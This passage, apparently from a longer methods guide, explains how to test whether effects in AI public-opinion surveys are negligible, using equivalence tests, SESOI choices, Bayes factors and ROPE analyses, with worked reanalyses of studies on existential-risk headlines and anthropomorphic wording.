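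The table gives the average change in three of the 13 outcomes, each on a five-point scale. Higher scores mean a more positive view of AI's impact on society, more confidence in safety testing, and more agreement that humans may lose control.

| Text | People | Impact on society | Safety testing | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | -0.29 |
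| Language models, plain | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | -0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | -0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | -0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | -0.40 | -0.32 | -0.14 |

The Doomsday readers' rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are with and without an effect. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 for impact on society and 37 for safety testing. Only these two of the 13 outcomes showed clear evidence of change. Three showed evidence of no change, and eight were inconclusive.

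With both technologies pooled, Bayes factors of about 4 to 9 favoured no difference between anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Ratings of impact on society differed by only about 0.03 points between the two wordings, and the published p-values and Bayes factors imply a 95% interval of roughly -0.07 to 0.12. This null result is much more informative than the Clearer Thinking one because it rules out effects even a third as large as the Doomsday packet's.

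The Doomsday check showed that the experiment could detect a change of 0.40 on one question and 0.32 on another, but not that it could detect a much smaller one. It also doesn't show that the experiment could detect changes in the outcomes that the Doomsday packet failed to move, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm. For those, an insensitive question could explain both null results.

The loss-of-control outcome shows how a flaw in design can create a null result. Doomsday readers seemed to become slightly less worried about losing control after reading about catastrophic risk, and the Bayes factor was inconclusive. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the much stronger claim that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Probably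 for that reason, agreement fell in all five groups, by 0.14 among Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 in the other four. Doomsday readers therefore probably became more worried relative to the other groups. Comparing the groups with each other would have been a better test than comparing one group before and after.

Hou and colleagues also dropped people who scored below 7 out of 9 on a reading test taken after each article, the practice Kane warns against. This removed 19% of those who read the plain text about language models, 12.5% of those who read the anthropomorphic version, and 5% or fewer in the other groups. The exclusions probably had little effect on the results, but repeating the analysis with all 900 responses would be an easy way to check.

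The researchers don't claim that describing AI in human terms has no effect. The effect may be too small to detect with 815 participants, or it may build up over repeated exposure, which a single reading session can't test. Within one session, what the text said about AI's dangers changed people's views far more than whether it described AI in human terms.

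## Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

To show that an effect is too small to matter, researchers first have to choose the smallest effect that would matter for the decision at hand, called the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI). They can then run an equivalence test, which can reject effects at least as large as the SESOI. If it does, the study supports the claim that the effect is too small to matter, which a non-significant result alone never does.

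In the Clearer Thinking experiment, people who saw longer descriptions of the AI concerns scored 0.14 points higher on the 0 to 4 scale, with a standard error of about 0.09 (assuming, as before, a standard deviation of 0.9). Suppose the team had set the SESOI at 0.25 points, the size of the coefficient for being a woman, which Travis M. calls non-negligible.

### Two one-sided tests

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which pharmaceutical researchers developed, starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the SESOI in one direction or the other. The researcher then has to produce evidence against that assumption. With an estimate $d$, a standard error $s$ and a SESOI of $\Delta$, the two test statistics are

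$$t_L = \frac{d + \Delta}{s} \qquad t_U = \frac{d - \Delta}{s}$$

The analyst first tests the lower bound, where $t_L$ is (0.14 + 0.25) / 0.09, or about 4.3. In a large sample, a value above 1.645 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the analyst can reject a fall in concern of 0.25 points or more.

For the upper bound, $t_U$ is (0.14 - 0.25) / 0.09, or about -1.2. It would have to be below -1.645 to be significant, and its p-value is about 0.11, so the data don't rule out a gain of 0.25 points.

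Both tests must be significant to establish equivalence, so analysts usually report only the larger p-value. Because that value was 0.11, the team could not conclude that the longer descriptions made too little difference to matter.

A confidence interval gives the same answer more quickly. TOST is significant exactly when the 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Here the interval runs from about -0.01 to 0.29, past the upper bound of 0.25.

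Using a 90% interval instead of a 95% one doesn't lower the standard, because each one-sided test has a 5% error rate in one tail and a 90% interval leaves 5% in each tail. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, explains that running two tests needs no correction because both must succeed. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5% or less.

### Combining it with an ordinary test

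An equivalence test and an ordinary test against zero answer different questions, and together they have four possible outcomes. The numbers in this table are invented, with a SESOI of 0.20:

| Estimate (standard error) | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (0.05) | -0.05 to 0.11 | No | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 0.10 (0.04) | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
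| 0.30 (0.10) | 0.14 to 0.46 | Yes | No | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| 0.10 (0.10) | -0.06 to 0.26 | No | No | Inconclusive |

In large samples, an effect can often be both statistically significant and negligible. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, illustrates this with an imaginary reading app. The app raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations in a trial with 100 pupils per group, and by 0.03 in a trial with 10,000 per group. Both results have a p-value of 0.034, but if the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is 0.2, the gain in the larger trial is clearly too small to make the app worth buying.

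The textbook chapter shows how a larger sample can also turn an inconclusive result into a clear one. In its example, researchers tire people by having them carry heavy boxes, and want to confirm that this doesn't affect their mood. The SESOI is half a point, and mood is 0.32 points lower in the tired group. With 15 people per group, neither test is significant. With 200 per group and the same difference, both tests are significant, so the researchers can say that mood fell, but by less than half a point.

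To show that an effect is big enough to matter, an analyst can run a minimum-effect test, which checks whether the whole interval lies beyond the SESOI. The estimate of 0.30 in the table would fail this test because its interval includes values below 0.20.

### When only one direction matters

Sometimes an effect in one direction would be bad news and an effect in the other would be harmless. A researcher can then drop one of the two tests. A non-inferiority test checks only that an outcome is not worse by more than the SESOI:

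$$\frac{d + \Delta}{s} \geq 1.645$$

This is the same as checking that the lower end of the 90% interval is above $-\Delta$. Medical researchers use this test when a new treatment is allowed to be slightly worse than the existing one, but not much worse.

A non-inferiority test suits many claims about AI messages. One example is the claim that catastrophe headlines "do not distract" from present harms. Headlines that made people worry more about those harms would not be a distraction, so only the lower bound is relevant.

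### Choosing the SESOI for an AI attitude survey

The best way to choose the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is to start with a decision that the result could change. Suppose an organisation that campaigns about bias and misinformation is invited to hold joint events with a group that campaigns about extinction. Its staff fear that people who hear about extinction will take present harms less seriously. If people rate the seriousness of present harms from 1 to 10, the average would drop by 0.2 points if one person in ten lowered their rating by two points and nobody else changed theirs. It would drop by 0.5 if one person in four did so. The staff can then decide the smallest drop that would make them decline the invitation, and use that as the SESOI.

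Researchers can also use costs to set the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI). If a short advert costs 5 cents per viewer and raises concern by 0.10 points, a longer explainer that costs 15 cents per reader has to raise concern by at least 0.30 points to be as good a use of money. The textbook chapter cites an analysis of training for older drivers, which found that a course costing $247.50 per person would still pay for itself if it cut the risk of a collision by 25%.

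Researchers can also use an **anchor question**, which asks respondents directly whether they have changed. In a study by Anvari and Lakens that the chapter describes, people completed a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart, and then said whether their mood had changed. Those who said it had changed "a little" had moved on average by 0.26 points on positive mood and 0.28 on negative mood, on a scale from 1 to 5. A survey team could do the same for worry about AI, using the average change among people who say they have become a little more worried as the threshold.

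But an anchor question measures how large a change one person would notice, and a small average change can hide noticeable changes in some people. If a third of readers became 0.3 points more worried and the rest didn't change, the average would rise by only 0.1. A campaign with a large audience might well care about an effect like that.

**Benchmarks** are the easiest option and the weakest. Common ones are 0.2 standard deviations for a difference between groups and 0.1 for a correlation. They aren't tied to any particular decision, so two reasonable benchmarks can give opposite answers. With the assumed standard deviation of 0.9, the Clearer Thinking gain of 0.14 points would fail the equivalence test with a benchmark of 0.2 standard deviations (0.18 points). It would pass with a benchmark of 0.36 standard deviations (0.32 points), which some researchers use for a different purpose. An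 effect from a comparable experiment is usually more informative. The packet of catastrophic-risk excerpts that Hou and colleagues tested, for example, moved ratings of AI's impact on society by 0.40 on a five-point scale.

Whatever the method, the researcher should fix the SESOI before seeing the data. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) do this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of invented AI hiring systems, to test whether applicants value a right to appeal more when the system wrongly rejects more people. If they don't, applicants probably value the right partly for its own sake.

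Before examining the data, Wang and colleagues published an analysis plan that treated any change of up to 0.05 in the probability of choosing a system as negligible. As wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, the changes in the value of an appeal, of opting for a human evaluation from the start, and of an independent bias audit stayed within that bound, but the change in the value of having a human involved in the decision did not. They also reported results for stricter and wider bounds, and the changes for appeals and for opting for a human evaluation stayed within even a bound of 0.03.

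An analyst who has already seen the data can still report which effect sizes the data exclude. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a paper on AI systems that grade other AI systems, calls the limits of these excluded ranges "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from claims of equivalence. The paper treats a result as inconclusive where the bound was too wide to be a sensible smallest effect size of interest (SESOI).

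### Do existential-risk headlines distract from immediate harms?

Hoes and Gilardi state in their title that existential-risk narratives "do not distract" from AI's immediate harms. They do not report a smallest effect size of interest (SESOI), so the calculations below give exclusion bounds, the limits beyond which the data rule out an effect.

The table lists every effect that Hoes and Gilardi report of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms. For capability, respondents rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each harm. For likelihood, they rated how likely the harm was in the next ten years, and for impact, how significant it would be if it happened. The adjusted p-values allow for the large number of hypotheses. The 90% intervals are reconstructed from the effects and raw p-values. Where the article gives a p-value of 0.00, which means below 0.005,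 the table shows the widest interval consistent with that bound.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Raw p | Adjusted p | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | < 0.005 | < 0.005 | 0.07 to 0.29 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | -0.07 to 0.35 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.63 |
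| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | -0.14 to 0.28 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | -0.42 | < 0.005 | 0.051 | -0.67 to -0.17 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | -0.13 to 0.35 |

The title's claim holds up well for capability and likelihood. All five estimates are positive and no interval goes below -0.14, so even a campaigner who cared about a drop as small as 0.2 points could rule one out. If anything, reading about extinction made people think immediate harms were slightly more likely.

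The impact ratings are harder to interpret because Studies 2 and 3 disagree. Study 3 found a rise of 0.11. Its p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.146, so, taken alone, the study excludes a drop of 0.2. But Study 2 found a drop of 0.42, with a standard error of at most about 0.15. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if the true effects were the same.

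The equal-weight average of the two studies' estimates is about -0.15 points, with a 90% interval from about -0.33 to 0.02. A drop of 0.5 points is outside that interval, but a drop of 0.2 is well inside it. The imaginary organisation could therefore accept the invitation if it only cared about drops of at least 0.5 points, but not if it also cared about drops of 0.2.

Even excluding 0.5 requires assuming that both studies estimate the same effect. If the true effect differed between them, as the 0.53 gap suggests, the average is more uncertain and its 90% interval widens to about -0.59 to 0.28.

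The difference between the studies could plausibly be real. In Study 2, each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, while in Study 3 everyone rated all of them. Half of the Study 2 participants were British, and everyone in Study 3 was American. Study 3 was partly an attempt to replicate Study 2, which is a reason to give it more weight but not to ignore the earlier result.

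Adjusting the p-values makes the drop in Study 2 easier to overlook, because it moves the p-value from below 0.005 to 0.051, just over the usual threshold. Adjusting for many tests protects researchers from claiming effects that don't exist, but when the main claim is that there is no effect, it makes that claim easier to defend. In a non-inferiority test, adjustment would make the claim harder to defend, because a stricter significance level widens the interval that has to fit above the lower bound.

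Hoes and Gilardi describe the impact results as "mixed" and conclude that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. That wording is fair, but the title goes further, as does the discussion section, where they write that the headlines do not reduce concern for immediate harms. A more exact summary would be that existential-risk headlines did not lower the perceived likelihood of immediate harms by more than about 0.15 points. Two studies gave conflicting results on whether the headlines lowered the perceived impact, and a drop of 0.3 points remains possible.

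Readers mostly remembered the title. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the result "rather definitive". It also quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

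The experiments also can't show whether extinction talk diverts attention within institutions or coalitions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the study counts against a simple, individual-level version of the hypothesis, but leaves open whether extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Narayanan thinks extinction talk hasn't harmed coalitions, since campaigners on both kinds of risk have benefited from each other's work.

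If the true effect on impact ratings is zero, a new study like Study 3 would need about 3.3 times as many people to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 0.2 points. That would be about 16,000 people with all four groups, or roughly half as many with only the existential-risk and control groups.

### Regression coefficients and sample sizes

The same test works for the coefficients that analysts use to decide which concerns drive AI risk perception. The invented coefficient for worry about AI-written school essays was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.05, so its 90% interval is about -0.02 to 0.14. That interval includes both zero and values above the SESOI of 0.10, so an analyst can't call the worry a driver or say that its effect is too small to matter.

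Claims of negligibility need large samples. For an experiment that compares two groups, these are the approximate numbers of people per group for an 80% chance of success if the true effect is zero:

| SESOI (standard deviations) | Equivalence, both directions | Non-inferiority, one direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 430 | 310 |
| 0.10 | 1,700 | 1,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,850 | 4,950 |

Halving the SESOI roughly quadruples the required sample. The required sample also grows quickly if the true effect is small but not zero. With a SESOI of 0.10 and a true effect of 0.05, an equivalence test would need about 4,950 people per group instead of 1,700. Planning for a true effect of exactly zero allows a smaller sample but makes an inconclusive result more likely.

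Overlapping concerns make the problem worse. In the earlier example of 16 concerns and 403 respondents, each coefficient had a standard error of 0.049. A 90% interval would therefore extend 0.08 either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit between -0.05 and 0.05 even if the estimate were exactly zero. The test is impossible to pass with fewer than about 1,000 respondents, and the study would need about 3,200 to have an 80% chance of passing when a concern's true coefficient is zero.

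A large survey can lead to a different error, in which equivalence tests dismiss concerns individually even though they matter as a group. The 16 concerns in that example each had a true coefficient of 0.061, and together they explain 49% of the variance in perceived danger. With a SESOI of 0.10 and about 3,800 respondents, each concern would have an 80% chance of being declared negligible. When concerns overlap this much, the SESOI should apply to the whole group or to a combined score.

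### How published null claims fare

*The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2025) tests how often published claims of "no effect" pass an equivalence test. It covers 135 such claims from the abstracts of 81 articles published between 2020 and 2023 in five leading economics journals. Fitzgerald reproduced the 876 estimates behind the claims and tested them against two lenient bounds, 0.2 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.1.

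For the average claim, between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed, depending mainly on which bound Fitzgerald used. Counting every estimate equally, over 39% failed with a bound of 0.2 standard deviations and over 69% with a correlation bound of 0.1. Fitzgerald also asked 62 researchers what failure rate they would consider acceptable. The median answer was 11% to 13%, but they expected 35% to 38%. To bring the rate for correlations down to an acceptable level, one would have to treat a correlation of 0.317 as practically zero, which is larger than nearly 75% of published effects in economics.

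A failed equivalence test means that the data can't rule out an effect of the size tested, so the null claim may still be true. Fitzgerald found that imprecise estimates contributed more to the failures than large ones did. The median estimate came from a sample of 3,558, almost nine times as many people as in the Clearer Thinking survey, so null claims from small AI attitude surveys would probably fail at least as often.

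### The objection that the bounds are arbitrary

Researchers can get the answer they want from an equivalence test by choosing a wide enough bound. For example, the Clearer Thinking gain fails the test with a SESOI of 0.25 and barely passes with one of 0.30. Preregistration doesn't fully solve this because, as Fitzgerald notes, a researcher who wants a null result can preregister a bound that is far too wide. Fitzgerald also says there is already strong evidence that researchers in medicine adjust their bounds to fit the results.

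Someone who reads a non-significant result as "no effect" without choosing a threshold is still ignoring effects up to a certain size. Nobody states that size, and it is larger when the sample is smaller.

Hartman and Hidalgo (2018) address a related problem in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*. Researchers often check that the people who received a treatment resemble those who didn't, and treat non-significant differences as proof of similarity. Groups are then more likely to pass the check when samples are small, because small samples are less likely to produce significant differences. Hartman and Hidalgo recommend starting from the assumption that the groups differ and requiring evidence that they are similar.

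They suggest that researchers choose the bounds from their knowledge of the subject, and offer 0.36 standard deviations as a default for researchers with no better basis for choosing. The value comes from Wellek's earlier work on equivalence testing and is supported by simulations of how much bias a difference between groups introduces. It has no bearing on how much a message must change people's views to be worth sending.

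More usefully, they recommend reporting the smallest bound at which the data would pass the equivalence test, which they call the equivalence confidence interval. It doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of SESOI, so readers can compare it with whatever effect matters to them. It is about ±0.29 points for the Clearer Thinking descriptions and about ±0.33 for the pooled impact ratings from Hoes and Gilardi.

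Fitzgerald goes further and argues that researchers shouldn't set their own bounds, but should ask independent experts or the people affected what the smallest meaningful effect would be and use the median answer. For the distraction question, a researcher could ask campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction separately. If the first group said 0.2 points and the second said 0.5, the two groups could draw opposite conclusions from the same impact ratings without either making a statistical mistake.

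## Using Bayes factors and other Bayesian methods

An equivalence test can rule out effects above a chosen size, but it can't measure how strongly the data favour "no effect" over "some effect". Bayesian methods can, but the analyst must specify which effects were plausible before seeing the data, and that choice can change the conclusion.

### How a Bayes factor can favour "no effect"

A prior is a probability distribution over the possible sizes of an effect before the data come in. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to produce the posterior, which is the distribution afterwards. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and it turns the odds before a study into the odds after it:

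$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{prior odds}$$

If the Bayes factor favours "no effect" by a factor of 4, someone who began with even odds should now think "no effect" 80% likely, and someone who began by thinking it 20% likely should now think it 50% likely. The Bayes factor is therefore not the probability that the effect is zero, which also depends on the prior probability.

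In Study 3 by Hoes and Gilardi, existential-risk headlines raised the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.11 points on a 10-point scale, with a standard error of about 0.146. This table shows how probable that estimate is for several possible true effects, compared with a true effect of zero:

| True effect | Relative probability of the estimate |
|---|---|
| -0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.33 |
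| 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.005 |

The Bayes factor for "some effect" over "no effect" is an average of how well each nonzero effect size fits the data relative to zero, weighted by the prior. A true effect of 0.11 fits slightly better than zero, but most other values fit worse, so the average can fall below 1, which favours "no effect".

A p-value can't do this because its calculation involves only the hypothesis of zero. If the estimate's error is roughly normal and the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, the Bayes factor has a short formula:

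$$\text{BF}_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{t^2}{s^2}} \times \exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2} \times \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the prior's standard deviation (not a test statistic), $s$ is the standard error and $z$ is the estimate divided by $s$. A Bayes factor above 1 favours no effect. With $t$ = 0.3, the square-root term for Study 3 is 2.29 and the exponential term is 0.80, so their product, the Bayes factor, is about 1.8.

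With the same prior and Study 3's p-value (0.45), a much smaller study with a standard error of 1 would give a Bayes factor of 1.0, which is no evidence either way. A much larger study with a standard error of 0.03 would give 7.6.

### How much the prior matters

The next table repeats the calculation with three priors. Each number shows how strongly the data favour the hypothesis named first. The Study 2 figures are minimums, because only an upper limit on its standard error is known.

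| Prior's standard deviation | Study 3: no effect over any effect | Study 3: no effect over a decrease | Study 2: any effect over no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 7 |

Researchers often require a Bayes factor of 3 or 10 before drawing a conclusion. Someone who wanted Study 3 to show "no effect" could pass the lower threshold just by using the widest prior. A wide prior gives a lot of weight to large effects, which fit the data badly, so it weakens the case for "some effect". With a standard deviation of 10, the Bayes factor for "no effect" would be about 52, even though ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 can change by at most 9 points.

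A prior standard deviation of 1 implies a one in three chance that five headlines about extinction would shift ratings of a different kind of harm by more than a full point. In Study 3, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, which was their subject, by only 0.31 points. A prior standard deviation of 0.3 is much easier to defend, and with it the evidence from Study 3 is weak.

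The distraction hypothesis predicts a decrease, so the more relevant comparison is between no effect and a decrease. The prior probability of a decrease was 0.5, but the estimate was positive, so the posterior probability is about 0.25. Multiplying the Bayes factor of 1.8 by 0.5/0.25 gives a Bayes factor of 3.6 for no effect over a decrease. Analysts should choose the direction before seeing the data, since choosing it afterwards could double the evidence for whichever direction the estimate took.

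Study 2, which found a drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms, gives a Bayes factor of about 10 in favour of an effect. Combining the two studies, assuming they estimate the same effect, gives a Bayes factor of about 1.2 in favour of no effect. This is almost no evidence, so the Bayesian analysis also fails to establish that headlines about extinction leave the perceived impact of immediate harms unchanged.

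Software defaults can make null results look stronger than they are. The BayesFactor package for the statistical language R uses a Cauchy prior (a bell-like curve with heavy tails) with a scale of 0.707 standard deviations, according to its manual, *Using the 'BayesFactor' package, version 0.9.2+*. This prior puts half the probability on effects larger than 0.707 standard deviations, or 0.64 points in the Clearer Thinking experiment. For the experiment's gain of 0.14 points, it gives a Bayes factor of about 2.8 in favour of no effect, close to the threshold of 3. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.3 points gives about 1.1. The safest practice is to base the prior on effects in similar earlier experiments, fix it in advance, and report how the result changes under narrower and wider priors.

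### The region of practical equivalence

The region of practical equivalence (ROPE) is the range of effects that an analyst treats as no different from zero in practice. *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (Kruschke, 2018) compares it with the 95% highest density interval (HDI), which contains 95% of the posterior probability and in which every value has a higher probability density than any value outside. The analyst accepts zero for practical purposes if the whole HDI is inside the ROPE, rejects zero if the whole HDI is outside it, and otherwise reserves judgement.

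With the prior of 0.3, the HDI for Study 3 runs from about -0.17 to 0.35. A campaigner who only cares about changes of at least 0.5 points can accept zero, but one who cares about changes as small as 0.2 cannot yet decide. For Study 2, the HDI runs from about -0.60 to -0.07, so neither campaigner could decide, even though the Bayes factor is 10 in favour of an effect. The two methods differ because the Bayes factor measures the evidence for any effect against zero, while the ROPE method checks whether the effect is large enough to matter.

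The ROPE method is very similar to an equivalence test. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that the two give identical results with a flat prior and the same interval width. Kruschke's rule is stricter by default because it uses a 95% interval, which is wider than the 90% interval in an equivalence test. But the 95% isn't derived from a chosen error rate. McElreath, another textbook author, recommends 67%, 89% and 97% because prime numbers are easy to remember.

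The posterior also gives the probability of effects of different sizes. If we pool Studies 2 and 3 with the prior of 0.3, again assuming that they estimate the same effect, the probability that the headlines lower impact ratings by more than 0.2 points is about 25%, and the probability that they lower them by more than 0.5 is far below 1%. An organisation could weigh these probabilities against the benefits of a joint campaign without classifying the result as "effect" or "no effect".

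One flaw in Kruschke's rule is that its result can depend on the scale used for the parameter. *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* (Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with siblings who test whether their hamster can smell unsafe cheese. The hamster is right 32 times out of 47, and the siblings treat success rates from 47% to 53% as guessing. The sibling who analyses the probability of success rejects guessing, because the HDI of 0.542 to 0.800 lies entirely above that range. Another sibling converts the same posterior to odds and has to reserve judgement, because the HDI of 1.02 to 3.61 overlaps the ROPE of 0.887 to 1.128.

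In AI surveys, the HDI's dependence on scale matters mainly for yes-or-no outcomes, where some analysts report odds ratios and others log-odds. Converting a 10-point scale to standard deviations doesn't cause the problem, because the conversion is linear. Etz and colleagues propose replacing the HDI with the interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior, which leads to the same conclusion on every scale.

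### The dispute over which method is best

An interval Bayes factor compares effects inside the ROPE with effects outside it. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) shows how to compute one from the same posterior draws that the ROPE method uses. For Study 3, with a ROPE of ±0.2 and the prior of 0.3, it favours a negligible effect by a factor of about 3.8. An analyst with a threshold of 3 would declare the effect negligible, although an equivalence test and the ROPE method are both inconclusive on the same data.

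*Decisions About Equivalence* (Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues, 2023) recommends the interval Bayes factor because it detected negligible effects in small samples more often than the equivalence test and the ROPE method. In the paper's simulations of experiments with 50 to 500 people per group, those two methods generally needed over 250 people per group to be useful, even with fairly wide bounds of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. However, the interval Bayes factor also wrongly classified effects as negligible more often.

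Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, reran the simulations with every method adjusted to have the same maximum rate of false "negligible" verdicts. The Bayes factor then performed almost identically to the ROPE method and to a frequentist test that is more powerful than the usual equivalence test in small samples. Keeping that rate at 5% required a Bayes factor threshold between 4.0 and 196.2, depending on the sample size, the bounds and the prior. With 100 people per group and bounds of 0.3, the threshold was about 58.

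Linde and colleagues reply in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests* (2024) that these results have little bearing on how researchers use the methods. They are right that hardly anyone sets a threshold of 58. But this makes Campbell and Gustafson's result more worrying for anyone who wants to claim that a concern doesn't matter, because every threshold that kept errors at 5% was higher than the customary 3.

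Linde and colleagues had counted "undecided" and "evidence of a real difference" as the same outcome. When Göppert, Meyen and Franz separated them in *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, they found that the interval Bayes factor was biased towards equivalence, and changing its thresholds symmetrically didn't remove the bias. A researcher who uses the interval Bayes factor to support a null claim about AI concerns should therefore also report an equivalence test or a ROPE analysis.

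### Correlated concerns remain a problem

Bayesian methods don't solve the problem of overlapping concerns. In the earlier example, worry about jobs and worry about inequality correlated 0.80 with each other, and 0.50 and 0.45 with perceived danger. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra predictors, gives an approximate Bayes factor for leaving inequality worry out:

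$$\text{BF}_{01} \approx \sqrt{N} \times \left(\frac{1 - R^2_{\text{both}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{jobs}}}\right)^{N/2} = \sqrt{400} \times \left(\frac{0.743}{0.750}\right)^{200} \approx 3.1$$

The figure of 3.1 means only that inequality worry adds little to the prediction once job worry is in the model. It isn't evidence that inequality worry doesn't matter, because when inequality worry is the only predictor, the same method favours including it by more than a billion billion to one.

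In the example with 16 equally important concerns, BIC favours dropping any one concern from the full model by about 9 to 1 if the sample correlations equal the true ones. An analyst who tested the concerns one at a time could therefore find strong evidence against all 16, although together they predict perceived danger well.

The ROPE method has a similar weakness when analysts apply it to one coefficient at a time. Suppose 400 people rate their worry about losing their own job and about other people losing theirs. The two worries correlate at 0.90 with each other, and each correlates at 0.30 with perceived danger. With a flat prior, each coefficient is about 0.16, with a 95% interval from -0.06 to 0.37. If the ROPE is ±0.10, the analyst has to reserve judgement on both.

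But the errors in the two coefficients are strongly negatively correlated, because the data can't separate the two worries' effects. The sum of the coefficients is therefore much more certain, with an interval from about 0.22 to 0.41. Two coefficients inside the ROPE couldn't add up to more than 0.20, so at least one of the worries is a non-negligible predictor. An analyst should look at the joint posterior, or at the sum, before dismissing a concern that is correlated with another.

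### What model averaging and shrinkage add

An analyst can fit a model for every possible combination of predictors and average the results, weighting each model by its posterior probability, instead of choosing one set of predictors. *A tutorial on Bayesian multi-model linear regression with BAS and JASP* recommends using several models whenever no single one dominates. The Bayes factors used to compare these regression models can also provide positive evidence that an effect is absent, as Rouder and Morey (2012) point out in *Default Bayes factors for model selection in regression*.

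A predictor's **inclusion probability** is the combined weight of all the models that contain it. *Thinking Through Parenthood*, a study of personality and parenthood, uses the usual interpretation that a predictor with a value above 0.50 probably belongs in the model.

Similar predictors split the inclusion probability between them. With BIC weights and equal prior probabilities for all models, each of the two job worries in the earlier example has an inclusion probability of about 53%. If the survey adds a third question that is just as closely related to the others, each question's probability falls to about 38%. An analyst using the 0.50 rule would drop all three, although the probability that at least one belongs in the model is almost 100%. As with joint tests, the remedy is to report one inclusion probability for each group of related concerns.

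The standard collinearity check, that every variance inflation factor (VIF) is below 10, would also miss this case, because each of the three job questions in the example has a VIF of only 6.8. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* used this check before averaging over 65,536 models, one for each combination of its 16 predictors.

Inclusion probabilities can also change a lot when the data change slightly. In the example of job and inequality worry, they are about 100% for job worry and 24% for inequality worry. If both raw correlations were 0.475, the same small shift as before, both probabilities would be about 97%.

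Averaging also makes the coefficients of overlapping concerns more unequal. An ordinary regression gives job worry a coefficient of 0.39 and inequality worry 0.14, while the averaged coefficients are about 0.47 and 0.03. The averaged coefficients may be good for predicting perceived danger, but they are a poor guide to which worry matters.

A shrinkage prior pulls every coefficient towards zero, most strongly where the data are least informative. If each of the two coefficients has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimates become about 0.30 and 0.17. The gap between them falls from 0.25 to 0.13, but their sum falls only from 0.53 to 0.48, because the data determine the sum more precisely than the gap. Shrinkage therefore makes the ranking of similar concerns less sensitive to noise.

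The *g*-prior, one of the options in the tutorial, doesn't do this. It shrinks all coefficients in a model by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Even a well-chosen shrinkage prior can't show which of two overlapping concerns is the cause. It moves the estimates closer together because it treats the two concerns alike, which may be wrong.

### Bayesian networks and rankings of influence

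A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. It is named after Bayes' rule, but using one doesn't involve testing hypotheses with Bayes factors. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) built one from a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. An algorithm searched for the arrows that best balanced fit against complexity in each of 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and the team combined the results into a single network. They used a prior only at the end, to keep the estimated probabilities away from 0 and 1.

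The team ranked the variables with Sobol indices. For a variable $X$ and an outcome $Y$, the index is

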